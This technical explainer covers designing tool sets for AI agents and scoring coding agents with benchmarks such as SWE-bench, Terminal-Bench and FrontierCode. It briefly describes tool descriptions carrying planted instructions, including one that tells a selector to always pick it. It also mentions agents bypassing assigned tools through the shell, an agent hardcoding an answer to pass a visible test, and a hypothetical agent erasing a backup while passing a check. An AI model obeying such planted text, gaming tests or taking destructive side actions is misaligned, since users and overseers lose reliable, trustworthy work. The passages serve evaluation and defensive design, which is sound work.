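GitHub and Vercel both shortened the list of tools that the model sees, but what the agent could do changed in different ways. In the retail test, the agent could do less.

| Case | Tools visible | What the agent could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | about 40 to 13 | The same, because it could open groups containing the rest |
| Vercel's d0 | 18 to 2 | More, because a shell runs almost any command |
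| Retail test, one tool removed | 3.7 to 2.7 lookup tools on average | Less, because it could no longer look up some information |

A short list of tools can permit almost any action, as Codex's single shell tool does. The number of tools affects how hard it is for the model to choose between them, while permissions determine what damage the agent can do. Vercel ran its shell inside a sandbox and describes d0's access to the data warehouse as read-only. An agent with read-only access can write any query without altering a record, whereas a single tool for deleting customers from a live database could do serious harm.

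An agent with a shell can also bypass its other tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a GitHub task with MCP tools attached. Only six of 21 runs used those tools exclusively. Others completed the task through the shell, and four called GitHub's API directly. Telling the agents which tools to use made little difference. When the researchers removed the login credentials for the alternative route, all 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls kept to the command line, while 11 of 17 runs assigned to MCP used only the MCP tools.

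### How much the harness matters

The main experiment in that study compared seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination. Each agent had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a supplied change to a file, commit it, open a pull request, and report how many files a folder contained. The researchers inspected the project afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report.

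The choice of harness had the largest effect on token use. A typical completed run took 14,660 input tokens with pi, a minimal harness, and 288,808 with qwen-code, about 20 times as many. Pi and a similar harness, Tau, cannot use MCP, but they completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment with ordinary command-line programs. Claude Code's own 27 tools took up about 22,000 tokens before the agent received any MCP tools or began the task, which is more than pi used in a typical completed run. The harnesses also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, so the length of the tool list explains only part of the gap, and the size of that part is unknown.

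The comparison between MCP and the command line was inconclusive. In 13 pairs of runs with the same harness and model, the MCP run used from 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs typically varied by a factor of 1.5, so most of the pairs showed no clear difference. Each interface failed in three of 19 runs. Alier Forment and colleagues tested only one task, so they could not show which interface is better in general. MCP would probably be the better choice for a service without a good command-line program.

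Tool sets are best compared using the same harness and model. Otherwise, a change in cost that seems to come from the tools may come from other things the harness puts in the prompt.

### Measuring what each tool contributes

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a way to find the tools that aren't earning their place. The marginal utility of a tool call is the probability that the agent will solve the task after the call, minus the probability just before it:

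Δᵢ = *P*(success | calls 1 to *i*) − *P*(success | calls 1 to *i* − 1)

Estimating these probabilities directly would mean restarting the agent many times from each point, so Iskandar and Gamez had another model, GPT-5.4, judge only whether each call had raised the chance of success. A tool's total is the number of its calls judged useful minus the number of its other calls, and they predict that a designer can remove any tool with a total of zero or less without lowering accuracy.

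The researchers tested this on 25 tasks that required an agent to fix software faults. The agent could consult error logs, developers' conversations and a list of planned work. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the totals were +25 for the logs, −35 for the conversations and −30 for the planned work. They then removed tools in groups and counted how many tasks each model solved.

| Sources available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
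|---|---|---|
| Logs, conversations and planned work | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The results match the predictions. Removing the two unhelpful sources also raised the average share of useful calls from 36% to 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the drop in accuracy without the logs amounts to three or four tasks per model. The removed tools could only read information, so the test does not cover tools that change things.

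Counting calls ignores how much each call helped. A tool with nine useless calls and one that reveals the cause of the fault would score −8, but removing it might make the agent fail the task. The list of planned work had a negative total even though the judge found 23 of its 76 calls useful. A low total is therefore a good reason to test removing a tool, but the decision should depend on whether the agent still succeeds without it.

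### A procedure for choosing tools

These results support building a tool set by experiment:

1. **List the actions the task needs.** To repair the failing function, an agent has to find and read the code, edit it, and run the tests. A trial by hand, as with the broadband request, will reveal any that are missing.

2. **Start with a few tools that cover the list.** Anthropic recommends building a few tools for important jobs and adding more from there. One tool can combine steps that always occur together, such as finding a free time and booking a meeting. The designer should set permissions separately, particularly if one of the tools is a shell.

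3. **Run the agent on realistic tasks and log every call.** The log should include the arguments, errors and tokens used. Repeated calls with invalid arguments suggest that a tool needs a clearer description. Workarounds and invented tools suggest that one is missing.

4. **Remove or add one tool at a time, then rerun the same tasks.** Changing several tools at once hides which one mattered. If two tools do the same job, removing either may have no effect while removing both causes failures, so the designer should return to the full set of tasks after each cut.

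5. **Confirm the final set on tasks that played no part in choosing it.** Anthropic used such tasks to make sure it had not merely fitted its tools to the examples it was working on. The designer should repeat the test after changing models, since the same unnecessary tool that ruined most of Flash-Lite's answers did no harm to Grok's.

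## Selecting tools step by step from a large catalogue

A hand-picked tool set suits an agent that does one kind of job. An AI office assistant may have to find an email for one request and check an invoice for the next, so a dozen tools won't cover its work. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to connect an agent to another service, because any harness that supports the standard can read the service's tool descriptions. The agent's catalogue (all the tools a system could show it) can therefore grow to hundreds of tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that an agent for a single cloud security service needs more than 921 tools.

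The harness can show the agent the whole catalogue or select a few tools, once per request or before every step. Selecting tools before every step helped Claude 4 greatly on the indirect requests in TRAJECT-Bench. But any selection may leave out a tool the agent needs.

### Shown, chosen and called

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, separate three questions about a tool call. Did the harness show the right tool? Did the model choose it? Did the call succeed? The overall chance of success is the product of the three:

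*P*(success) = *P*(shown) × *P*(chosen | shown) × *P*(call works | chosen)

If a tool call depends on three steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the call succeeds 73% of the time. A designer who measures only the overall success rate can't tell whether to improve the selection, the tools' names or the arguments. Wrong arguments, for example, call for better tool descriptions. Anthropic reports in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* that adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in internal tests.

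Errors in choosing and calling tools account for a minority of failures when the right tools are visible. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using real services, providing the required tools and about 11 others for each task. An automated diagnosis of roughly 6,900 failures attributed 9.0% to choosing the wrong tool, 6.9% to malformed calls, 10.5% to not using a tool at all and 10.3% to not recovering from an error. The other 63.3%, which better tool selection would not directly fix, were mistakes in understanding the task or using the results, such as stopping before the answer was complete.

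### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to contain the right tool even if the harness picks tools at random. Repantis and colleagues correct for this with a measure called bits over random:

bits over random = log₂(observed success / chance success)

Success here means only that the list contains the right tool. If one tool in a catalogue of *N* is right and the harness shows *K* of them, chance success is *K*/*N*. For a catalogue of 500 tools and a selector that always includes the right one, the values are:

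| Tools shown | Chance success | Bits over random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 20% | 2.3 |
| 500 | 100% | 0 |

Each additional bit doubles the factor by which the selector beats chance. Doubling the list's length subtracts one bit unless the longer list contains the right tool more often.

A list can score high and still be bad for the agent. A selector that shows three tools and includes the right one only half the time scores 6.4 bits, far more than one that shows 100 tools and always includes the right one. The agent would probably do much better with the list of 100. The measure is useful for comparing lists that contain the right tool about equally often, or for detecting a selector that succeeds only because it shows so many tools.

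If *R* of the *N* tools in a catalogue would be useful, the chance that a random list of *K* tools contains at least one of them is 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*)/C(*N*, *K*), where C counts the ways to choose a list. *The 99% Success Paradox* applies this to a catalogue of 58 tools, four of them useful. Five random tools include a useful one 31% of the time, so a perfect selector scores 1.7 bits. Twenty random tools include one 83% of the time, so a perfect selector scores only 0.3 bits. This rule counts a list as successful if it contains any one of the four, but an agent that needs all four could still fail, as the retail agent usually did without one required tool.

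Repantis and colleagues also used the measure to train a small program that sets the length of the list for each request. A separate scorer ranks the tools, and the program moves down the ranking, deciding after each tool whether to stop. If the list contains the right tool, the program's reward is the number of bits, which is larger for a shorter list. On a catalogue of 370 functions, its lists averaged 7.4 tools and contained the right one for 90.3% of requests. A fixed list of 50 tools contained the right one for 90.8%.

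How far the program can narrow the list of tools depends on the scorer that ranks them. In another catalogue, the tool for questions about time dilation had a name like `reflect_notes`, which shares no words with the request. Keyword matching ranked the right tool first only a third of the time there, so the program showed about 81 of 100 candidates.

To test whether shorter lists help a model choose, the researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists for 120 requests and forced it to pick exactly one tool each time. They retrained the program for this test, and it now stopped after 2.2 tools on average.

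| List | Right tool shown | Chosen when shown | Shown and chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive length | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

When the list included the right tool, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time with adaptive lists and 87.1% with fixed five-tool lists. The two percentages cover different requests, because the five-tool lists included the right tool for more of the hard requests, where other tools were similar to it. On the 78 requests where the scorer ranked the right tool first, both methods always showed it, and Claude chose correctly 96.2% of the time with adaptive lists and 94.9% with five-tool lists, a difference of one request. Over the whole test, the five-tool lists did slightly better because they left out the right tool less often. The test did not check whether Claude supplied the right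 arguments.

### Showing only the next necessary tool

A tool can match the request and still be useless at the current step. Babu and Iyer therefore propose filtering tools by the information each one needs before it can run (its preconditions) and the information or change it produces (its effects).

In their dentist appointment example, the harness starts with the date, a description of the appointment and the new time, and the goal is an updated event.

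1. The filter finds the tools that can run with the known information. The search tool can run, but the update tool cannot, because it needs the event's ID.
2. It adds the effects of each such tool to the known information and repeats the process, trying shorter sequences first, until a sequence reaches the goal. Here the shortest is to search and then update.
3. It shows the model only the first tool in that sequence.
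4. After the search returns the ID, the filter runs again and shows only the update tool.

A tool that requires *R* and produces *E* can run in state *s* if *R* ⊆ *s*, and running it changes the state to *s* ∪ *E*. The tool for creating events never appears, because a new event would not help the agent update the old one.

Babu and Iyer compared this filter with five other ways to choose which tools to show the model. They used four models, a catalogue of 100 tools, and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files.

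| Visible tools | Average number | Success | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 0.61 | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 0.72 | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool that can run now | 5.73 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 1.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Next necessary tool | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2,405 |

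A badly chosen short list of tools led to worse results than the full list. Keyword matching cut the number of visible tools by 95% and lowered success by 22 points. Listing every tool that could run did little better, since many of those tools didn't help with the task.

The 0.99 is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks. The tasks were synthetic, each with a single intended path. The researchers supplied every tool's preconditions and effects, the starting information and the goal in the form the filter needed, which gave it much of the answer. The model saw one tool and was told to pick a visible tool, so it had only the arguments to decide. In a real office, somebody would have to write and maintain those descriptions and translate each request into a goal. If the only visible tool failed, the agent would have no other way to proceed, so Babu and Iyer suggest adding recovery tools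 in that case.

The gain in success came entirely from two of the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0.48 with all tools to 0.94 with the filter, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro rose from 0.83 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite scored 1.00 even with every tool visible. The filter helped Sonnet 4 mainly by cutting its token use from 24,858 to 1,819 per task.

A harness can also learn which tool tends to come next, without anyone writing preconditions. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) stores successful past runs as a tree in which each branch is a sequence of calls. The harness finds the branch that matches the agent's calls so far, then ranks the tools that came next by how often they did so and by how closely the current conversation resembles the earlier ones. If it finds no match, it compares the conversation with the tools' descriptions.

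The researchers tested this on a catalogue of 128 deliberately similar tools for retail and telecom customer service. When they replaced every wrong call with the right one before the next step, GPT-5.4 chose the right next tool 61.9% of the time with five tools visible and 57.2% with all 128. When the model had to continue from its own choices, it completed 58.3% of requests with about 30 tools visible and 58.2% with the full catalogue. The selection cut input tokens per step by 61% but did not make the agent more reliable.

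Choosing which tools to show by description alone also did badly here. On a smaller version of the catalogue, xAI's Grok 4.20 chose correctly 62.4% of the time with every tool visible, 35.8% with the ten tools whose descriptions best matched the conversation, and 70.8% with ten tools selected from past runs.

### Whether a large catalogue still confuses newer models

Older, smaller models got worse as their catalogues grew. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 500 requests, each with one right tool. As the number of visible tools rose from 10 to 100, each model's accuracy fell from roughly 98% to 88%. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can process very long prompts, then fell from 87.4% at 500 tools to 65% at 2,000.

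Shortlisting ten of the 2,000 tools helped Gemini only if the selection was good. Accuracy rose to 76% with an embedding-based selector, which compares meanings, but fell to 59% with a common keyword method, because that method listed the right tool for only 61% of requests. Even the embedding-based selector listed the right tool for only 88% of requests, and Gemini failed to choose it about one time in eight when it was listed.

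*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of newer models. It studies gateways, programs that collect tools from many services and pass them to an agent. Four of the gateways show the agent every tool, while three let it search for tools when it needs them. The researchers ran 150 tasks in customer management, finance and travel through each gateway, and included as many as 1,500 real tool descriptions that were irrelevant to the task. They judged success by the final state of the environment.

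| Irrelevant tools added | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, every tool shown | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4, every tool shown | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1, search on demand | 47.5% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4, search on demand | 85.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |

With every tool visible, GPT-5.1 lost ten points and GPT-5.4 about four, but neither lost a noticeable amount at 500 tools. This fits an earlier exploratory run by the same team, in which GPT-5.1's success rate with every tool visible went from 52.3% to 54.0% as the number of irrelevant tools grew from 158 to 358. That range of tool counts is too small to show that large catalogues are harmless.

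Each result in the main experiment comes from a single run of the tasks, and GPT-5.4's average loss is about six tasks in 150. The four gateways that showed every tool also differed from one another by more than this average loss. With 1,500 extra tools, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.3% of tasks through one gateway and 78.0% through another. How a gateway presents its tools therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

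Zheng and colleagues removed any extra tool that overlapped with the task, so their experiment provides little evidence about similar tools. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on natural hazards, added tools that could plausibly help. An agent with six general tools, including search and Python, scored 9.8 points higher than one with all 170. The score did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the agent combining results from similar tools as if they were comparable, even though the tools made different assumptions about units or variables.

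A universal limit on the number of tools is therefore unlikely. Anthropic warns in its documentation for the *Tool search tool* that Claude's choices get significantly worse beyond 30 to 50 tools. GPT-5.4 performed no worse with 500 irrelevant tools, but an agent may have trouble with far fewer than 30 if ten of them are different ways to update a customer's record.

### Cost, delay and overflow

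Showing a model every tool in a large catalogue uses many tokens, even if the model always chooses correctly. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, adding 1,500 tools raised GPT-5.4's usage from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per model query when it was shown every tool, but only from 9,100 to 12,600 with search on demand.

Searching takes time, because the agent has to find a tool before it can use it. With no extra tools, tasks took an average of 30.1 seconds with search and 20.8 seconds without it. With 1,500 extra tools, search was faster, averaging 38.7 seconds compared with 64.1 without it. Adding a search step to a small catalogue would therefore not save time.

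If a catalogue is large enough, its tool descriptions no longer fit in the model's context window, which is the most text it can process at once. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on ten tasks with catalogues of different sizes. The model completed nine tasks with all 42 tools visible and eight with 200. It completed none with 2,000 because the descriptions overflowed the window. With only ten tasks, the drop from nine to eight doesn't show whether the extra tools confused the model. The result at 2,000 doesn't depend on the small sample, since a prompt too long for the window will fail on any task, but it also doesn't measure how well the model chooses tools.

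### Letting the agent search for tools

Search on demand gives the agent a small tool for finding other tools. Claude's version takes up about 500 tokens and typically loads three to five tools per search. Anthropic recommends always keeping the three to five most-used tools visible and letting the agent search for the rest. GitHub Copilot's tool groups and routing serve the same purpose. In Anthropic's internal tests with large catalogues, search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The stronger model gained less, as in Babu and Iyer's experiment.

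Weaker models may not be able to use the search reliably. One gateway in *GatewayBench* required the agent to find a service first and then a tool within it. GPT-5.1 completed only 23.3% of tasks through this gateway, even with no extra tools, and often called tools that did not exist instead of following these steps. GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% through the same gateway.

Search also misses tools. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents pass fewer tasks when a search replaces a list of tools that people have marked as relevant. The harness therefore needs a way to recover from misses, and a poor one can be very slow. In one of Rai's exploratory tests, a small model picked the agent's tools from search results. With 2,000 tools in the catalogue, the search found what the task needed only 44% of the time. The agent could request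 more tools without limit, and it finished four of ten tasks at an average of 223 seconds each. When Rai let the agent search the full catalogue after a miss and capped further requests at two, it finished nine tasks at 16 seconds each.

Selection offers some protection against malicious tools, whose descriptions can contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. In *GatewayBench*, attacks hidden in tools or in the data they returned succeeded 47.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 when it saw every tool, and 30.9% with search. But an attacker can also target the selector. Rai added a tool whose description said to always select it, and a language model acting as selector included it in all 39 tasks. Permissions are therefore still needed to block dangerous calls when a malicious tool is selected.

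### Calling tools through written code

Tool results take up space in the prompt, as tool descriptions do. In ordinary tool calling, the model outputs one structured request at a time, and the harness copies each full result into the prompt. A harness can instead present the tools as functions in a programming language. The model then writes a short script that calls them, the script runs in a sandbox, and only the script's printed output returns to the model.

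*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants the circumference of a circle and the area of a square. Ordinary calling takes two requests, while a two-line script makes both calls. The benefit is much larger when the tools return a lot of data. In Anthropic's example, the task is to find which team members overspent their travel budget. With 20 people and 50 to 100 expenses each, ordinary calling puts 1,000 to 2,000 expense lines into the prompt, and the model has to add them up. A script can fetch and add the expenses, compare each total with the limit and print two or three names. Anthropic measured that scripts cut average token use by 37% on complex research tasks.

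Rai compared the two methods on 119 simulated business tasks with three open-weight models. In the code version, the agent searched for tools and then wrote a script. Along with the functions, Rai supplied descriptions Rai had written of what each tool returns, such as a list of invoices with certain fields. Rai also did a further run without those descriptions.

| Model | Ordinary calls, all tools shown | Code | Code without return descriptions |
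|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code used 70 to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls, and success clearly improved for Qwen and Nemotron. Gemma's small gain could be chance. Part of the benefit may come from the search, since the agent using ordinary calls saw all 42 tools. In another comparison, both versions started from the same short selection of tools, and code still raised Qwen's success from 82.4% to 98.3%. The other two models improved too, but the evidence for them was weaker because the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates.

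The return descriptions mattered because the model writes the whole script before it sees any result. If it guesses a field name wrong, the script fails or computes the wrong thing. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with ordinary tool calls.

A script can also make twenty calls before the model or a person sees the result of the first. Anthropic recommends scripted calls for operations that are safe to repeat, which include looking up expenses but not paying them.

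## Scoring software work with a project's own tests

After choosing the task and tools, a designer still needs a way to check the agent's work. When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that will fail if the bug returns. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns past fixes into scored tasks with such tests, and later benchmarks use the same method.

### From a past repair to a scored task

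On GitHub, users report faults and ask for features in posts called issues. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues built and scored their tasks in six steps:

1. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept about 11,400 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.

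2. They split each change in two. The edits to test files became the tests for the task, and the remaining edits became the reference solution, the known good answer.

3. They restored the code to its state just before the change and installed the software it depends on.

4. They ran the tests without the reference solution and then with it. A test that fails without it and passes with it is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether a patch repairs the fault. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which shows whether a patch breaks something that used to work. Dropping every task that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test left 2,294.

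5. They gave a model the issue and the earlier code, but not the new tests. The model returned a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

6. They restored the earlier code again, added the new tests, applied the model's patch and ran both groups. A patch solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

The researchers also removed tasks whose tests called a function that the reference solution introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. They set up one software environment by hand for each release of each project. Newer benchmarks generally use containers, which package the code with the system files and libraries it needs, so every attempt starts from the same state.

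Each model in the original experiment received the issue with some files picked by a keyword search and wrote its patch in one attempt, rather than working in a loop. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Its score fell to 1.22% when the search supplied more text, even though the search found more of the right files. Claude 2 solved 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the reference solution changes, and 5.9% when it received only the lines around those changes. Narrowing the input to those lines tripled its score, but a user who reports a fault rarely knows which lines cause it.

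### Three patches for one fault

Suppose a calendar app has a function, `to_minutes`, that converts "1h30m" into 90. A user opens an issue: "The function gives an error if the hours or minutes are missing. I typed 2h and expected 120." A programmer on the project fixed the function and added tests for "2h" and "45m". The project already had tests checking that "1h30m" gives 90 and that "abc" gives an error.

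Three agents attempt the repair. Patch A counts a missing part as zero if the other part is present. Patch B counts any missing part as zero, even if both are missing. Patch C handles missing minutes, as in the user's example, but not missing hours.

| Test | Old code | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2h" gives 120 (fail-to-pass) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "45m" gives 45 (fail-to-pass) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
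| "1h30m" gives 90 (pass-to-pass) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "abc" gives an error (pass-to-pass) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Task solved | | Yes | No | No |

Patch B fails because "abc" contains neither hours nor minutes, so the function now returns 0 and treats a typing mistake as a zero-length meeting. Patch C fixes the problem the user saw but gets no credit for it.

Patch C would have counted as a solution if the original programmer had tested only "2h". About 60% of SWE-bench's tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. One test can try several inputs, so many of these tests may still catch a partial repair, but that depends on what the original programmer thought to check.

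### Tests as feedback and tests as a score

Visible tests help an agent correct its work, but they can also lead it to stop too early. If "2h" were the only visible test, an agent could write Patch C, see the test pass and finish. It could even add only a line that returns 120 for "2h".

When the tests are hidden, the agent has to work out from the issue and the code what a correct repair would do. A careful agent writes its own tests, perhaps including one for "45m". Hiding the tests makes the score more trustworthy, but it also means that an agent that misreads the issue gets no correction.

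An agent working on a SWE-bench task can run the project's old tests as it works, because they are in the restored code. The test for "abc" would have exposed the fault in Patch B. The new tests are hidden from it, so it would have to think of trying "45m" itself to find the fault in Patch C.

A designer can also describe the hidden tests without showing them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task that asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. According to the instructions, hidden tests will compare the agent's results with the original's on cases such as empty networks, and the agent's version must be at least 5,000 times faster. The agent can write its own tests for the same cases. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, objects that such detailed instructions leave the agent nothing to infer, whereas real users leave a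 lot unstated. The detail makes it easier to attribute a failure to the agent, but the score then shows little about how the agent handles an ordinary request.

### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

The tests for `to_minutes` are unit tests, which check one piece of code in isolation. An integration test checks that several pieces work together, and an end-to-end test operates the whole program as a user would.

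| Kind of test | Example in the calendar app | Faults it can catch | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | `to_minutes` turns "2h" into 120 | Errors inside one function | Milliseconds |
| Integration | The booking code calls `to_minutes` and stores 120 in the database | Mismatches, such as a database that expects hours | Up to a few seconds |
| End-to-end | A program opens the app, books a two-hour meeting and looks for it in the calendar | Faults anywhere along the user's path, such as a dead button | Seconds to minutes |

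Unit tests are quick enough for an agent to run after every edit, and a failure points to a small piece of code. But they can all pass while the app is unusable. End-to-end tests come closer to checking what the user cares about, but they take more time to write and run, and a failure could come from almost anywhere in the app. A sensible arrangement is to let the agent use unit tests freely and save most of the end-to-end tests for scoring.

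End-to-end tests are also flaky more often than unit tests, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, for example because a page loads slowly or an outside service doesn't respond. Unit tests can be flaky too if they depend on random numbers or on the order in which they run. Tests that depend on the date have a related fault. The notes to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a newer benchmark built much like SWE-bench, record that tests requiring the year to be 2025 were removed. Even the reference solution would have failed them from January 2026.

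When every test must pass, even slightly flaky tests can cause a correct patch to fail. If each of *n* tests independently fails by chance with probability *q*, a correct patch fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. SWE-bench's tasks have a median of 51 tests besides those for the fault itself. With 52 tests that each fail by chance once in a thousand runs, a correct patch fails about 5% of the time. Running the reference solution ten times beforehand would reveal the flakiness in only about 40% of such tasks.

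Flaky tests can also introduce errors when a task is built. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once before and once after applying the reference solution. A flaky test that failed the first time and passed the second would have looked like a fail-to-pass test, even if it had nothing to do with the fault. Rerunning failed tests reduces such errors, but it also gives a patch with an intermittent fault more chances to pass.

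### Scoring the final state of a machine

Terminal-Bench scores jobs that a patch captures poorly, such as recovering a database or training a model. The agent works in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, inside a container that holds the task's files. The harness gives the agent instructions and a time limit. When the agent stops, the harness copies the required files to a separate container and runs the checks there. According to Epoch AI, each task also comes with a solution script that a person has verified.

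Terminal Bench 3.0 was briefly called Frontier-Bench, until the project's community voted for the current name, as Revelo's *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0* reports. The outputs of its 74 tasks include database snapshots, disk images of whole machines, mathematical proofs and music scores.

Suppose the task is to recover deleted orders from a damaged database. The verifier would load the agent's snapshot and check that every order is there with the right total. It would accept any method of recovery. An agent that recovered the orders and then erased the only backup would pass unless the designer thought to check the backup.

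Agents can use the internet from inside the containers. The instructions tell them not to look for solutions, and Terminal-Bench's developers found this instruction surprisingly effective. The developers still had to remove two tasks from the next version because solutions were public.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Its developers removed eight tasks from version 3.0 and fixed 19 that had flaky checks, unclear instructions or similar faults. They also gave agents eight hours per task, so the strongest models now rarely fail because they run out of time. The developers can regrade the files that earlier agents produced if they change only a verifier, but if they change the tasks or the agents' resources, they have to run the agents again, and old scores are no longer comparable.

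Harder versions of a benchmark matter because models that score about the same on an old version can differ widely on a new one. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) compares SWE-2, the company's own coding model, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. SWE-2 scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 92.8% to Astra's 89.9%. On the harder version 4, it scored 27.3% to Astra's 57.9%, a gap of about 20 tasks.

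### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, because many of its tests were faulty and some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* keeps the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests but requires larger code changes. Its reference solutions average 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for SWE-bench. Engineers built the containers, people checked the tests for flakiness, and experts added missing requirements to vague issues. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. Another 276 come from startups' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private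 ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. The models may have scored lower on the private tasks because they were less familiar with the code or because the tasks were harder.

The limits on a run also affect these scores. GPT-5 scored about 23% on the public tasks in Scale Labs' original results and 41.8% on its later leaderboard. Scale Labs does not explain the difference, but some of its runs had a spending cap and at most 50 turns, while others had no cap and up to 250 turns. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also reports that scores improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits.

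The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct patches, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

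If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 70% without passing any of them, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Scale AI had removed outdated tests before this audit, but that revision was much too small to fix the problems OpenAI found.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A patch can pass every test and still be one a maintainer would reject, as METR's researchers found when they read their agent's submissions. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's attempt to score whether a maintainer would accept a patch. Maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria that a patch to their project would have to meet.

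| What the criterion covers | How the harness checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch does what the task asks | Hidden tests |
| The project still builds and follows its formatting rules | The project's own commands |
| The agent's new tests detect the fault | The harness runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch stays within the task | Limits on which files, and how many lines, it changes |
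| The code is well designed and readable | A model judge, which is a language model that decides whether a criterion is met |

The harness rejects any test the agent adds that also passes on the old code, because such a test is no evidence that the repair worked. For example, an agent repairing `to_minutes` might add a test that "1h30m" gives 90, but the old code already passes that test.

Hidden tests can also fail a good patch because a function name or error message differs from the one in the tests. FrontierCode can have a language model adapt the tests to the patch before running them. This lets more kinds of correct solutions pass, but the score then depends partly on the model not weakening the tests.

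One FrontierCode task requires a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a multi-line message and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so no test of the output could have caught the problem. The patch still failed the maintainer's criteria, because the first line would be separated from the rest if someone later changed where the function sends warnings.

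Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more of the criteria that a patch must meet to be mergeable. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding the same fault in a neighboring piece of code when the request mentions only one. Patch C would fail for that reason. The scores fell unevenly:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
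| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark, but its own model lost more than half its score, which is some evidence against a bias in that model's favor. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria.

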